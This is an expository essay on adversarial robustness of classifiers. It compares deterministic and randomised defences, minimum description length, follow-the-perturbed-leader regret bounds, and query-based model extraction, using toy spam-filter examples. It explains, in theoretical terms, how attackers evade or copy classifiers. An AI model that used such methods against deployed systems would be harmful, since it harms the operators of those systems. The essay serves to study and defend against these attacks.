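# Adversarial robustness of deterministic and randomised classifiers

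## What are deterministic and randomised classifiers, and what counts as an attack?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "stop sign" or "speed limit" to a photograph. Machine learning produces such rules from labelled examples. The usual measure of their quality is the share of new inputs from the same source as the examples that they label wrongly. This measure doesn't account for people who choose inputs to fool the classifier, such as spammers or someone who wears a wig to pass a face check in another person's name. Adversarial robustness is the study of how well classifiers perform on such inputs.

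NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the subject back to theoretical work from 1988 and to two papers from 2004 on fooling spam filters. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a systematic way to fool neural networks. One of them coined the term *adversarial example*: an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one, that a person would still label as before, and that the classifier labels wrongly. Feeding such inputs to a finished classifier is an evasion attack. (Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, are a separate subject.)

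### Adversarial risk

To make "slightly" precise, researchers choose a way to measure the distance between inputs and set a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance the attacker may move an input. For images, the distance might be the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any single pixel.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, set out the definitions in a form that covers both deterministic and randomised classifiers. A deterministic classifier h is a function from inputs to labels: same input, same label, every time. Its 0-1 loss on an input x with right label y is 0 if h(x) = y and 1 otherwise. The attacker may replace x with any x′ at distance ε or less. The adversarial risk is then

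Rε(h) = E [ sup loss((x′, y), h) ],

where the sup (for practical purposes, the maximum) runs over every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the average E runs over labelled inputs (x, y) as nature supplies them. So: take an input, find the worst replacement within the budget, record the loss there, and average. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate.

Suppose a spam filter reduces each email to a single number, and only two emails arrive, equally often: a legitimate one at 2 and a spam one at 5. Filter A labels everything at 4.5 or above as spam. Without an attack, it labels both emails correctly, so its ordinary risk is 0. Now suppose an attacker has a budget of ε = 1, meaning that each email's number can move by up to 1. The attacker can lower the spam email to 4, and Filter A lets it through. The legitimate email can rise only to 3, so Filter A still labels it correctly. The two losses are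 1 and 0, and the adversarial risk is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. Filter B, with its threshold at 3.5, has an adversarial risk of 0 at the same budget, because the spam email cannot go below 4 and the legitimate one cannot go above 3.

At ε = 2, no filter can reach an adversarial risk of 0. Both emails can now move to 3.5, and any label a filter returns there is wrong for one of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that, in general, an adversarial risk of 0 requires the classes to lie at least 2ε apart. Here 2ε is 4, but the gap is only 3.

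The formula keeps the label y fixed while x changes. This makes sense only if the budget ε is small enough that the correct label stays the same, and choosing such a budget is a judgement about the application. The budget is a mathematical stand-in for changes that leave the attacker's purpose intact. Attackers outside the laboratory don't think in terms of ε. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without optimising anything.

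### Classifiers that draw their answers

A randomised classifier maps each input to a probability distribution over labels and draws its answer from that distribution. Its expected 0-1 loss is one minus the probability of the correct label, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. The formula for adversarial risk is the same as for a deterministic classifier. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises this expected loss, as in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021).

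Suppose we mix the two filters, using Filter A with probability 0.4 and Filter B with probability 0.6 for each incoming email. At ε = 1 the spammer moves the spam email to 4. Filter A passes it and Filter B catches it, so the loss is 0.4 and the adversarial risk is ½ · 0.4 = 0.2. This risk is lower than Filter A's but higher than Filter B's, so mixing filters does not necessarily reduce the risk.

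Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* that the same input, such as the email at 4, can fool a randomised classifier on some draws and not on others. The email therefore has a probability of success rather than a fixed status as an adversarial example.

The randomness can enter in several places:

- A randomised ensemble is a finite set of deterministic classifiers, from which the system draws one for each input with fixed probabilities. The mixture of Filters A and B is an ensemble of two. Game theorists would call it a mixed strategy.
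- Input noise means adding a random η to the input before a fixed classifier h₀ sees it, so that the output is h₀(x + η). Related defences resize an image to a random size or pad it with zeros at random.
- Weight noise means adding a random z to the learned parameters w₀ of a network, so that each input meets a slightly different network, with parameters w₀ + z.
- Some defences put the noise into the network's internal activations instead.

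Gnecco Heredia and colleagues treat ensembles, input noise and weight noise as one construction. Each is a probability distribution over a base set of deterministic classifiers, and the probability of a label at x is the total probability of the classifiers that return it. For input noise, the base set consists of copies of h₀, each with its input shifted by a different noise value η. Theorems about mixtures can therefore cover defences that are implemented quite differently.

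Randomised smoothing belongs with these defences by name, but in its ideal form it is deterministic. It starts from a base classifier f and labels x with the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[ f(x + noise) = c ].

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses Gaussian noise and proves that g's label cannot change within a certain radius of x. The probability in the formula is a definite number for each x, so g is an ordinary function from inputs to labels. If f labels 70% of noisy copies of x correctly, a classifier that adds noise once and answers is wrong 30% of the time, while g is never wrong. If f labels only 45% correctly in a two-class problem, the one-shot noisy classifier is wrong 55% of the time and g is always wrong.

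*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls g the "ideal" smoothed classifier. In practice, when the base classifier is a neural network, software estimates the vote from a sample of noisy copies of the input, typically 100 at prediction time. If the base classifier labels 70% of all possible noisy copies correctly, a vote of 100 almost never goes wrong. If it labels only 52% correctly, the right label fails to win a majority more than a third of the time, so the deployed system is still randomised. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) removes this randomness by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that the same noise patterns are applied to every input.

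### What the attacker knows, and when

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. An attacker may know the classifier's code, weights, training set and defence, or none of these. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, though the attacker can often send inputs and see the labels or confidence scores that come back. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to succeed. A grey-box attack assumes partial knowledge. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights or, in the version that Sharad and colleagues test, the network but not the defence.

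The usual labels for attackers, such as "white-box", don't specify whether the attacker knows the outcome of a randomised classifier's draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the whole classifier, can compute any gradient and can send unlimited queries, but who neither knows nor influences the randomness. From here on, "white-box" has that meaning. A query attacker learns about the classifier only from its outputs on inputs the attacker chooses.

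Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a seed by a fixed procedure, so keeping the draw secret is an engineering task. Anyone who has the seed can predict every draw, which makes the classifier effectively deterministic for them. Sharad and colleagues therefore require a seed that the attacker cannot guess. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the source code can also tamper with the random number generator.

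The benefit of randomness depends on whether the attacker commits to an input before or after learning the draw. Secrecy alone is not quite the right condition, because a draw that has not happened yet needs no hiding. The theory of online algorithms treats this distinction in detail. An online algorithm must respond to requests one at a time without knowing what comes next, and theorists compare its performance with that of the best solution in hindsight. They distinguish three adversaries. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but not the results of its coin flips, so it must fix the requests in advance. The adaptive online adversary can react to what the algorithm has done so far, but must make each of its own moves before learning the algorithm's next one. The adaptive offline adversary knows everything, including the coin flips. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues proved in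 1994 that randomness gives no advantage against this last adversary, since some deterministic algorithm can match any performance guarantee that a randomised algorithm achieves against it.

If the attacker must choose x′ before the classifier is drawn, the expected loss is the sup over x′ of the average over draws. If the attacker sees the draw first, it is the average over draws of the sup over x′, which is never smaller and can be much larger. Suppose the defender has only Filter A, which misses spam below 4.5, and Filter C, which labels as spam only what lies between 3.5 and 5.5. (Filter B would beat both, but suppose the defender doesn't have it.) With ε = 1, the spammer can move the email from 5 down to 4, which fools Filter A, or up to 6, which fools Filter C, but no single position fools both. If the defender chooses between the filters by tossing a fair coin after the email arrives,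 the spammer gets through half the time, whereas a spammer who sees the result of the toss before moving the email gets through every time.

The definition of an ensemble in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) requires the system to pick a member independently of the input, so that the attacker cannot tamper with the choice.

In an intermediate case, the defender tosses the coin once, on the day of deployment, and keeps the result. This gives no advantage on any single email to a spammer who has to write every email in advance, because the odds are still even. A spammer who can watch the results needs only one test email at 4. If it gets through, Filter A is in force; otherwise Filter C is, and the spammer sends the next email at 6. Against an attacker who adapts, a random draw protects only until the filter's responses reveal its result.

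Some people who change their inputs are hardly attackers. Loan applicants who learn what a scoring rule rewards may change their behaviour to pass it. Effort limits them more than distance does, and the change may make them more creditworthy. The formula above, which holds the correct label fixed, does not describe them well.

### One try or many

Adversarial risk measures the expected error on a single try, or equivalently the long-run average over many separate inputs. Lucas and colleagues instead measure whether the attacker gets at least one misclassification in N tries with the same input. The email at 4 has a 40% chance of getting past the random mixture of Filters A and B on each try. If it is sent ten times, with a fresh draw each time, the chance that it gets through at least once is above 99%. Filter B alone would block all ten attempts, while Filter A alone would let the email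 through on the first.

The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A forger at a border gate may get only one chance, while someone uploading a banned video from throwaway accounts can try as often as they like and needs to succeed only once. Sharad and colleagues define a formal game between attacker and classifier in which the attacker may submit only one modified version of each starting image. This rule stops trivial variants of one success from counting as further successes, but it also excludes attackers who keep trying. Two papers that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same randomised classifier without either being wrong.

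### Description length

So far the deterministic classifiers have simply been given. In practice a learner selects one from a great many candidates, and one long-standing principle is to select a short one. The description length of a model is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as data compression: a regularity in the data is whatever allows a shorter description of it. In its simplest, two-part version, as Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states it, the learner selects the hypothesis H that minimises

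L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D with the help of the hypothesis.

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrate this for classifiers with a sender and a receiver who have the same table of examples, except that the receiver's copy lacks the labels. The sender wants to supply the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit them one by one, at one bit each for a yes-or-no question, or transmit a rule followed by a list of the examples it gets wrong. In their scheme, the list starts with the number of exceptions, k, and then uses log₂ of "n choose k" bits to identify which of the n examples they are.

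Suppose the table holds 340 emails. A simple rule takes 20 bits to write down and mislabels three of them. Stating that there are three exceptions takes about 7.4 bits and identifying them takes about 22.6, so the exceptions take 30 bits and the whole message takes 50. A more elaborate rule takes 60 bits and mislabels none, but stating that there are zero exceptions still takes 7.4 bits, which brings the message to about 67. Sending the raw labels would take 340 bits. Two-part MDL selects the 20-bit rule because its message is the shortest, even though the rule makes more mistakes than the elaborate one.

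Quinlan and Rivest want this outcome because a rule that fits every known example may have fitted accidents of the sample, and a smaller, imperfect rule often does better on new cases. But the list of exceptions exists only in the message. The learner deploys the 20-bit rule without it, so the filter still mislabels those three emails, and an attacker who knows of them needs no perturbation budget. The 60-bit rule has no such known errors, though it may have others close by. MDL is designed for low average error on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and the sum L(H) + L(D | H) does not include ε.

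Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, calculate how badly two-part MDL can do in the worst case. Even when the code offers a short description of a classifier with a 10% error rate, for some combinations of code and data source two-part MDL selects a classifier with an error rate close to 28%, however many examples it gets. In these cases it selects models that are too long, because the plain sum of the two code lengths puts too little weight on the length of the model, L(H). Multiplying L(H) by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of examples restores the guarantee.

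Description length depends on the code, so saying that one network is "simpler" than another means little unless the code is specified. Each code corresponds to a prior probability over classifiers, with a 20-bit description matching a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Choosing a code therefore means deciding beforehand which classifiers are plausible. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. Using the shortest computer program as the standard removes much of this freedom for large data sets, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. To write down a neural network's weights, the learner also has to round them to some precision, and the choice of precision changes the balance between the two parts of the sum, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes.

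### The two claims

One claim to test is that short deterministic models are easier to exploit than long ones. Three possible reasons need separate treatment. A query attacker needs to learn little to recover a 20-bit rule. A short rule may be unable to encode the detail needed for a safe boundary around each class. And an opponent who knows a deterministic learner's procedure can predict what it will do next.

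The other claim, made by many designers of defences, is that randomness protects a classifier. Lucas and colleagues quote one team, writing in 2018, who said that randomisation "makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". They argue instead that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness and can make a defence worse. Whether either side is right depends on whether the attacker has white-box or query access and gets one try or many. It also depends on whether the randomised classifier must outperform the members of its own mixture or every deterministic classifier.

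One claim can also hold without the other, because length and randomness are separate properties. The coin toss between Filters A and C takes only a few more bits to describe than the two filters do, so a randomised classifier can be very short. A smoothed neural network is deterministic in its ideal form, but in any code that spells out the weights, it takes at least as many bits to write down as the network inside it.

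## Can an opponent force a deterministic learner into error?

Predictability is the suspected weakness of deterministic models that has the cleanest proof. The proof comes from online prediction, where a learner answers a long series of yes-or-no questions, finds out the right answer after each one and may revise its model as it goes. For example, a mail filter might have to predict whether a sender's next message will be spam before it arrives, using only the sender's record. A sender who has the filter's code can run a copy each morning to see the prediction, then send an advertisement if the filter expects a genuine message and a genuine message if it expects spam, so that the filter is wrong every day.

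We can compare the filter with two constant predictors, one that labels everything as spam and one that labels nothing as spam. Exactly one of the two is wrong each day, so over T days their errors add up to T and the better one makes at most T/2. The filter makes T errors. Its regret, meaning its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight, is therefore at least T/2, or 500 errors in 1,000 days. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, start from this problem and conclude that the learner has to randomise.

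A filter that tosses a fair coin each day, after the sender has committed to a message, makes T/2 errors on average whatever the sender does. This is a weak result, because the filter averages T/2 errors even when every message is spam. The aim is a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. No learner can guarantee zero regret. If the sender picks labels by tossing a fair coin, every learner averages 500 errors in 1,000 days, while the better of the two constant predictors, chosen afterwards, averages about 487.

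This argument does not depend on the length of the filter's code. A 60-bit learner fails as surely as a 20-bit one if the sender knows it. Length matters when the sender knows only that the filter is on a list of 2ᴸ possible learners. The sender can then run every learner on the list that fits the predictions so far, and do the opposite of what most of them predict. Each time the real filter gets an answer right, it has disagreed with the majority (or there was a tie), so at least half of the remaining learners drop out. This can happen at most L times. A filter from a list of about a million, which takes 20 bits to single out, will therefore get at most 20 answers right. The same limit applies to a program with a secret key of 20 random bits. Tossing a coin every day is equivalent to using a key that grows by one bit a day.

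### MDL as following a leader

Hutter and Poland study a pool of reference predictors, which the literature calls experts. An expert can be a constant or an elaborate program. In each round the learner picks one expert, and then every expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The learner suffers the loss of the expert it picked. Each expert i also has a known complexity kⁱ, and the complexities must satisfy Σ e^(−kⁱ) ≤ 1, which makes them valid lengths for code words. (The unit is the natural logarithm, so one bit counts as 0.69.)

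An obvious strategy is to follow the leader, that is, to pick the expert with the smallest loss so far. With infinitely many experts there may be no smallest loss, so Hutter and Poland add a penalty and consider the expert that minimises

past loss + complexity.

This rule has the same form as two-part MDL. Suppose a code treats each expert as wrong with probability p in every round, and let η = ln((1−p)/p). Using an expert that got s labels wrong to encode the labels takes s · η units, plus an amount that is the same for all experts. Once the expert's own length k is included, the total is smallest for the expert that minimises s + k/η. At an assumed error rate of about 27%, η equals 1 and the MDL choice is exactly the leader with a complexity penalty. A code that assumes a higher error rate has a smaller η, and so puts more weight on simplicity.

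Without the penalty, following the leader can go wrong in almost every round. Hutter and Poland borrow an example from the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which one expert has the losses 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other ½, 0, 1, 0, …:

| Round | Past losses (first, second expert) | Leader | Losses this round | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | 0, ½ | 0 or ½ |
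| 2 | 0, ½ | first | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, ½ | second | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1½ | first | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 1½ | second | 0, 1 | 1 |

The lead switches between the two experts every round, each time just before the new leader errs. After 100 rounds, the experts have total losses of 50 and 49.5, while the learner that follows the leader has a total loss of at least 99.

A complexity penalty protects the learner against this particular sequence. If the first expert is simpler by 10 units, half a point of loss never outweighs the difference, so the learner stays with the first expert and loses only 50. But the opponent can make the simple expert wrong and the other one right for the first ten rounds, which cancels the simple expert's advantage, and then go back to alternating. Over 1,000 rounds the learner loses 1,000, the simple expert about 505 and the other about 495. A smaller η lengthens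 the opening phase but doesn't change the outcome. If the penalty is so large that the learner never leaves the simple expert, the opponent can make that expert wrong in every round.

### Following the perturbed leader

The statistician James Hannan described a remedy in 1957, and Kalai and Vempala simplified and improved it in 2003 under the name "follow the perturbed leader". In Hutter and Poland's version, it works like this:

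1. For each expert, draw a random number qⁱ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the chance of exceeding any a ≥ 0 is e^(−a).
2. Set a learning rate η.
3. Pick the expert that minimises past loss + (kⁱ − qⁱ)/η.
4. Observe the losses of all the experts, add them to the totals and go on to the next round.

Each expert thus gets a random bonus on top of its penalty. In the example above, with equal complexities, the two experts are always half a point apart after the first round, and the chance of picking the current leader is 1 − ½e^(−η/2). For η = 0.1, that is about 52%. Over 100 rounds, the learner's expected loss is about 52, compared with 99 for the follower. The learner can still learn despite the noise. If one expert is always right and the other always wrong, its expected number of errors in 100 rounds is only about five, compared with 50 for a fair coin.

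The proof rests on how smoothly the choice responds to new losses. Without noise, a tiny change in the totals can switch the learner from one expert to the other with certainty. With noise, the odds shift a little. Hutter and Poland compare the learner with an imaginary one that uses the same rule but can see the current round's losses before picking. They prove that the imaginary learner's expected total exceeds that of any expert i by at most kⁱ/η. The real learner is only one round of losses behind. Hold the noise of all the other experts fixed: expert j gets picked if its own qʲ exceeds some threshold, and one more round of losses moves that threshold by at most η. For an exponential distribution, such a move changes the probability by at most a factor of e^η, wherever the threshold lies. This costs the real learner at most ηL over the whole game, where L is an upper bound on its expected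 total loss. The regret is therefore at most

ηL + k/η,

and setting η = √(k/L) gives 2√(kL).

That last step assumes that the learner knows which k to use. With n experts of equal complexity, k is ln n for all of them and the √(kL) bound holds. Its order is the best possible for a game of T rounds, since Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2013) note in *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* that no learner can guarantee a regret much below √((T/2) ln n) when T and n are large. With unequal complexities, the right η depends on the complexity of the best expert, which nobody knows beforehand. Hutter and Poland then set η = 1/√L and get a bound of (k + 1)√L, which is weaker because k is outside the square root.

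To bring the complexity term back inside the square root, they group the experts by complexity, run a separate perturbed leader with its own learning rate in each group, and let another perturbed leader choose among the groups. Over a million rounds, with a learning rate that doesn't require knowing the number of rounds in advance, the plain version guarantees a regret of at most about 695,000 against an expert 1,000 bits long, while this hierarchy guarantees at most about 90,000. Against a 20-bit expert, the plain version has the slightly better guarantee, 15,900 compared with 18,800. An opponent can force a deterministic learner into a regret of 500,000 in the same game with just two experts.

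The randomised learner still has a complexity penalty, so it prefers short experts, much as MDL does. Its guarantees are strongest when a short expert does well. The opponent exploits MDL's deterministic choice of model, so a learner can randomise that choice and keep the preference for short models.

### Why the noise has to be fresh

The noise in the steps above can be drawn once or in every round. As with the coin tossed once on the day of deployment, the expected total is the same unless the opponent can watch and react. If the noise is drawn once, with η = 0.1 and draws of 1.2 and 0.5 for the two experts, the first expert has a head start of 7 points for the rest of the game. An opponent who sees the learner's choices can make that expert lose until the learner switches, which reveals the head start, and then go back to alternating.

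If the learner draws fresh noise in each round, its past choices contain no information about its next draw. Hutter and Poland prove that all their bounds for a fixed sequence then also hold against an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices. The proof requires that the learner sees the losses of all the experts, so it doesn't cover a learner that sees only the loss of the expert it picked.

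Drawing fresh noise each round also makes a regret far above the average less likely. Devroye and colleagues point out that a single draw has a fairly high chance of producing such a regret, even against an opponent who cannot react. With independent draws, by Hutter and Poland's bound, a learner with an expected loss of 5,000 will end up within about 274 of it with a probability above 98%. But fresh noise also makes the learner switch between two experts with equal losses in about half of all rounds. Devroye and colleagues instead let the noise drift, adding or subtracting ½ at random for each expert in each round. In 10,000 rounds with two experts, the expected number of switches is then at most about 510, though they prove this only for an opponent who fixes the losses in advance.

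The learner needs to randomise only because it has to give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the mail filter may instead report a probability, such as "60% spam", and that this report loses 0.4 if the message is spam and 0.6 if it isn't. The filter can then report the probability with which the randomised filter would have answered "spam". Its loss is certain to equal the randomised filter's average loss, without any randomising. More generally, Hutter and Poland note that a deterministic learner can match the randomised guarantee whenever both the set of allowed predictions and the loss function are convex. Roughly, this means that the learner may average predictions, which it can't do with yes-or-no labels, and that the loss of the averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses.

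### MDL when nobody is working against it

Committing to one model can lead to large losses even without an opponent. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares MDL with Bayesian mixture prediction, which averages all the models' forecasts, weighting each by the model's prior probability and by how well it has predicted so far. The paper assumes that one of the models in the class generates the data. That model has prior weight w, which is 2⁻²⁰ for a 20-bit model.

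For the Bayesian mixture, an older theorem by Ray Solomonoff limits the total expected squared error of the forecasts over all time to ln(1/w). For a 20-bit model, this limit is about 14. Poland and Hutter prove a corresponding limit of 1/w + ln(1/w) for one form of MDL in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004). For the same model, that limit is more than a million. Both methods converge on the truth, but MDL may take exponentially longer.

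An example with 1,000 equally weighted models shows the gap. The true model predicts 1 for ever. Each of the others predicts a run of 1s and then 0s for ever, and each switches at a different time. For 999 rounds in a row, exactly one surviving model predicts that a 0 comes next. The mixture counts all the surviving models, so it gives the 0 a small probability, and its total squared error stays below 1.3. The MDL predictor in this theorem compares only the best description that ends in 0 with the best one that ends in 1. These tie in every one of the 999 rounds, so it gives each symbol a probability of ½, and its total squared error is about 500. The more usual kind of MDL predicts with a single model. If it breaks ties unluckily, it can pick the wrong model in every one of those rounds and give the 0 a probability of 1.

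These are worst cases, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the class of models and the prior. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (2004), Poland and Hutter show that the exponential gap can occur even when every model is a biased coin, but that MDL's error stays small if the prior weights are well arranged. For models with continuous parameters, independent data and a reasonable prior, MDL and the mixture perform about equally well.

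Bayesian averaging does not defend against the hostile sender either. A filter that computes a mixture and answers with the more probable label is still deterministic, so the sender can run a copy of it to predict its answers. Solomonoff's bound fails here because the labels no longer come from a model that is in the class and ignores the filter's answers. The regret bound for the perturbed leader requires no assumption about where the data come from, and it has the same form as the mixture's bound up to a constant factor.

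### Does the randomness itself help?

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the usual reading of such results in a blog post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. The algorithm in the title, by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, gives each of n experts a weight of 1, predicts with the heavier side and halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Each time the algorithm errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to ¾ or less. The best expert, with m errors, still has a weight of (½)ᵐ. After M errors by the algorithm, then, (½)ᵐ ≤ n(¾)ᴹ, which works out as

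M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomised version answers "spam" with a probability equal to the share of the weight held by experts who say "spam", and its expected number of errors is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of which errs 100 times, the bound is about 251 errors for the deterministic version and 144 for the randomised one. The difference comes from close votes. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, when slightly more than half of the weight is wrong, the deterministic version always errs, while the randomised one errs about half the time.

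The first bound also limits how many errors an opponent can force. If one of 2²⁰ experts is never wrong, m is 0 and the deterministic algorithm errs at most 48 times, whoever picks the labels. The hostile sender can keep the filter wrong for ever only because both constant predictors keep erring too. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomness can roughly halve the number of errors in this game when the best expert makes at most k errors. The optimal randomised learner's expected number of errors is half of the best known deterministic bound, which was already close to optimal.

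Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but disputes that randomness deserves the credit for the better bound. If the opponent has a copy of the random bits, the bound no longer holds, even though the learner makes the same predictions as before. On this view, the gain comes from assuming that the opponent cannot read those bits. Yudkowsky expects the deterministic version to do better on ordinary problems, which have no such opponent. The arithmetic supports this. If 70% of the weight is on "spam" and 70% of such messages are spam, always answering "spam" is wrong 30% of the time, while answering "spam" with a probability of 70% is wrong 42% of the time.

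The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson stated the general principle behind this in the comments on the post. For a fixed probability distribution over inputs, the expected loss of a randomised strategy is an average of the expected losses of the deterministic strategies it mixes, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the randomised strategy. This proof applies to any mixture of classifiers facing a fixed source of data.

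Aaronson said that worst cases are different, and gave an example. A string of n bits contains n/4 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. Any deterministic procedure may have to look at n/4 + 1 bits, because whatever order it follows, some string has zeros in the first n/4 places it checks. Looking at random positions finds a one after about four tries on average, for every string. With a million bits, the deterministic procedure may need 250,001 looks, while random looking still needs about four on average. Yudkowsky answered that "worst case" here really means an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that theorists assume this, but said they do so because they don't presume to know what inputs will arrive.

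The opponent doesn't have to be very clever. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better guesser can stop the losses by choosing at random. Programmers face a milder version of the problem even without an opponent. One programmer wrote in the same discussion that software components are for reuse, and it helps not to have to worry about what kinds of input they will receive. A deterministic component tuned to one input distribution can fail on another.

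According to another comment in the thread, a short deterministic algorithm tends to have a worst-case input that is also easy to describe. In online prediction, the sequence that defeats a learner is "whatever this program does not predict", which takes only a few more bits to write down than the program itself. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives that sequence far more weight than a typical sequence of the same length. For a 1,000-bit learner the weight is still below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives little reason to expect such a sequence by accident. But simplicity, as MDL measures it, does not protect a learner from its worst-case sequence.

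The two sides are mostly answering different questions. In a single round of yes-or-no prediction against a known distribution, the best deterministic answer is at least as good as a coin toss. Against an opponent who knows the learner's code and picks the label, every deterministic answer is certain to be wrong, while a coin toss is wrong half the time. Which result applies depends on whether the data depend on the learner's procedure, and whether they can also depend on its random draws. Yudkowsky is right that a random draw is worthless once the opponent knows it, but that doesn't make a secret draw worthless. Where an opponent exists, Aaronson's argument is stronger, because keeping a draw secret is much easier than outguessing a skilled opponent.

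Sometimes, though, a better deterministic rule removes the worst case. No such rule exists in the prediction game, because the opponent chooses the labels. Someone who attacks an image classifier after training usually cannot choose the labels. They can alter a picture of a stop sign within the budget ε, but its correct label is still "stop sign". This is why the deterministic Filter B could stop a spammer who knew exactly how it worked. Whether a random mixture of classifiers helps against such perturbations depends on which inputs fool which classifiers. People who adapt to a scoring rule fall between the opponent who chooses the labels and the attacker who cannot.

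Poland and Hutter show that in classification, MDL's total expected squared error is finite for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an opponent, provided the labels come from a model in the class. The bound is 21/w, where w is the prior weight of that model, or about 22 million for a 20-bit model. The result also requires that the learner be told the right label after every input, so it does not cover a classifier that has stopped learning.

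## Is a short model easier to reconstruct from its answers?

Once a classifier has stopped learning, an opponent can no longer mislead it with chosen labels, but can still send it inputs and look at the answers. A query attacker who collects enough answers may be able to copy the classifier (model extraction), search the copy for weak spots in private, and then use them against the original. Short models may be easy to copy because there are so few possible ones.

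### Counting the candidates

In a code where no code word is the beginning of another, at most 2ᵏ models have descriptions of k bits or fewer. An attacker who knows the code can use a model's answers to rule out candidates. If some input always splits the remaining candidates evenly, 20 answers identify a filter with a 20-bit description. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives this limit as log₂|C| queries for a list C of candidates. An attacker who uses randomness and accepts a one-in-four chance of failure still needs at least log₂|C| − 1 queries.

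A filter with a single threshold is especially easy to reconstruct. If the threshold lies at one of 2²⁰ positions, an attacker can find it in 20 queries by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare this binary search with passively watching the filter label random inputs. An observer needs on the order of a million examples to locate the threshold to within one millionth of the range, because few examples fall near it.

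Now suppose that each candidate lets through exactly one of 2²⁰ possible messages, like a password. Such a filter also takes 20 bits to write down, but each blocked message rules out only one candidate, so the attacker needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case.

Bshouty's survey describes a quantity that separates these cases, the extended teaching dimension t. Take any labelling of the inputs, whether or not a candidate produces it, and find the smallest set of inputs whose labels leave at most one candidate standing. The largest such set, over all labellings, has size t. The best possible attacker then needs at least t queries, at least log₂|C| queries, and at most

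(t / log₂ t) · log₂|C| + t.

For the threshold filters, t is 2, because two neighbouring positions with different labels determine the threshold, and the formula gives at most 42 queries. For the password filters, t is 1,048,575, because ruling out all candidates but one requires checking all messages but one.

The difficulty also depends on which inputs the attacker may choose. Wang and Dughmi consider classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line. If the attacker may query only points from a fixed pool, and these points lie along a convex curve, each point can be separated from all the others by a line, and the problem is as hard as guessing the password. An attacker who may query any point in the plane needs a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that such fast learning always depends on halving the list every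 few queries, but the question is open.

Finding the right query also takes computation. Bshouty describes a simple rule, which is to always query the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. It never needs more than ln|C| times the optimal number of queries, or about 14 times for a 20-bit model. To find that input, though, the software has to go through the list of candidates, which is feasible for a million candidates but not for 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

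An attacker who can live with an imperfect copy doesn't need clever queries at all. By a standard result in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), it is enough to collect

m = (1/r) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

random labelled inputs and pick any of the N candidates that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy then disagrees with the original on at most a share r of inputs from the same source. With r and δ both at 1%, a 20-bit model takes about 1,850 examples and a 1,000-bit model about 70,000. The number of examples does grow with length here, but only in proportion, and for long models the harder part is often the computation needed to find a candidate that fits.

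How useful such a copy is depends on which messages it gets wrong. For example, a copy of the password filter that blocks everything is wrong only about the one message the filter lets through, which is the message the spammer wants.

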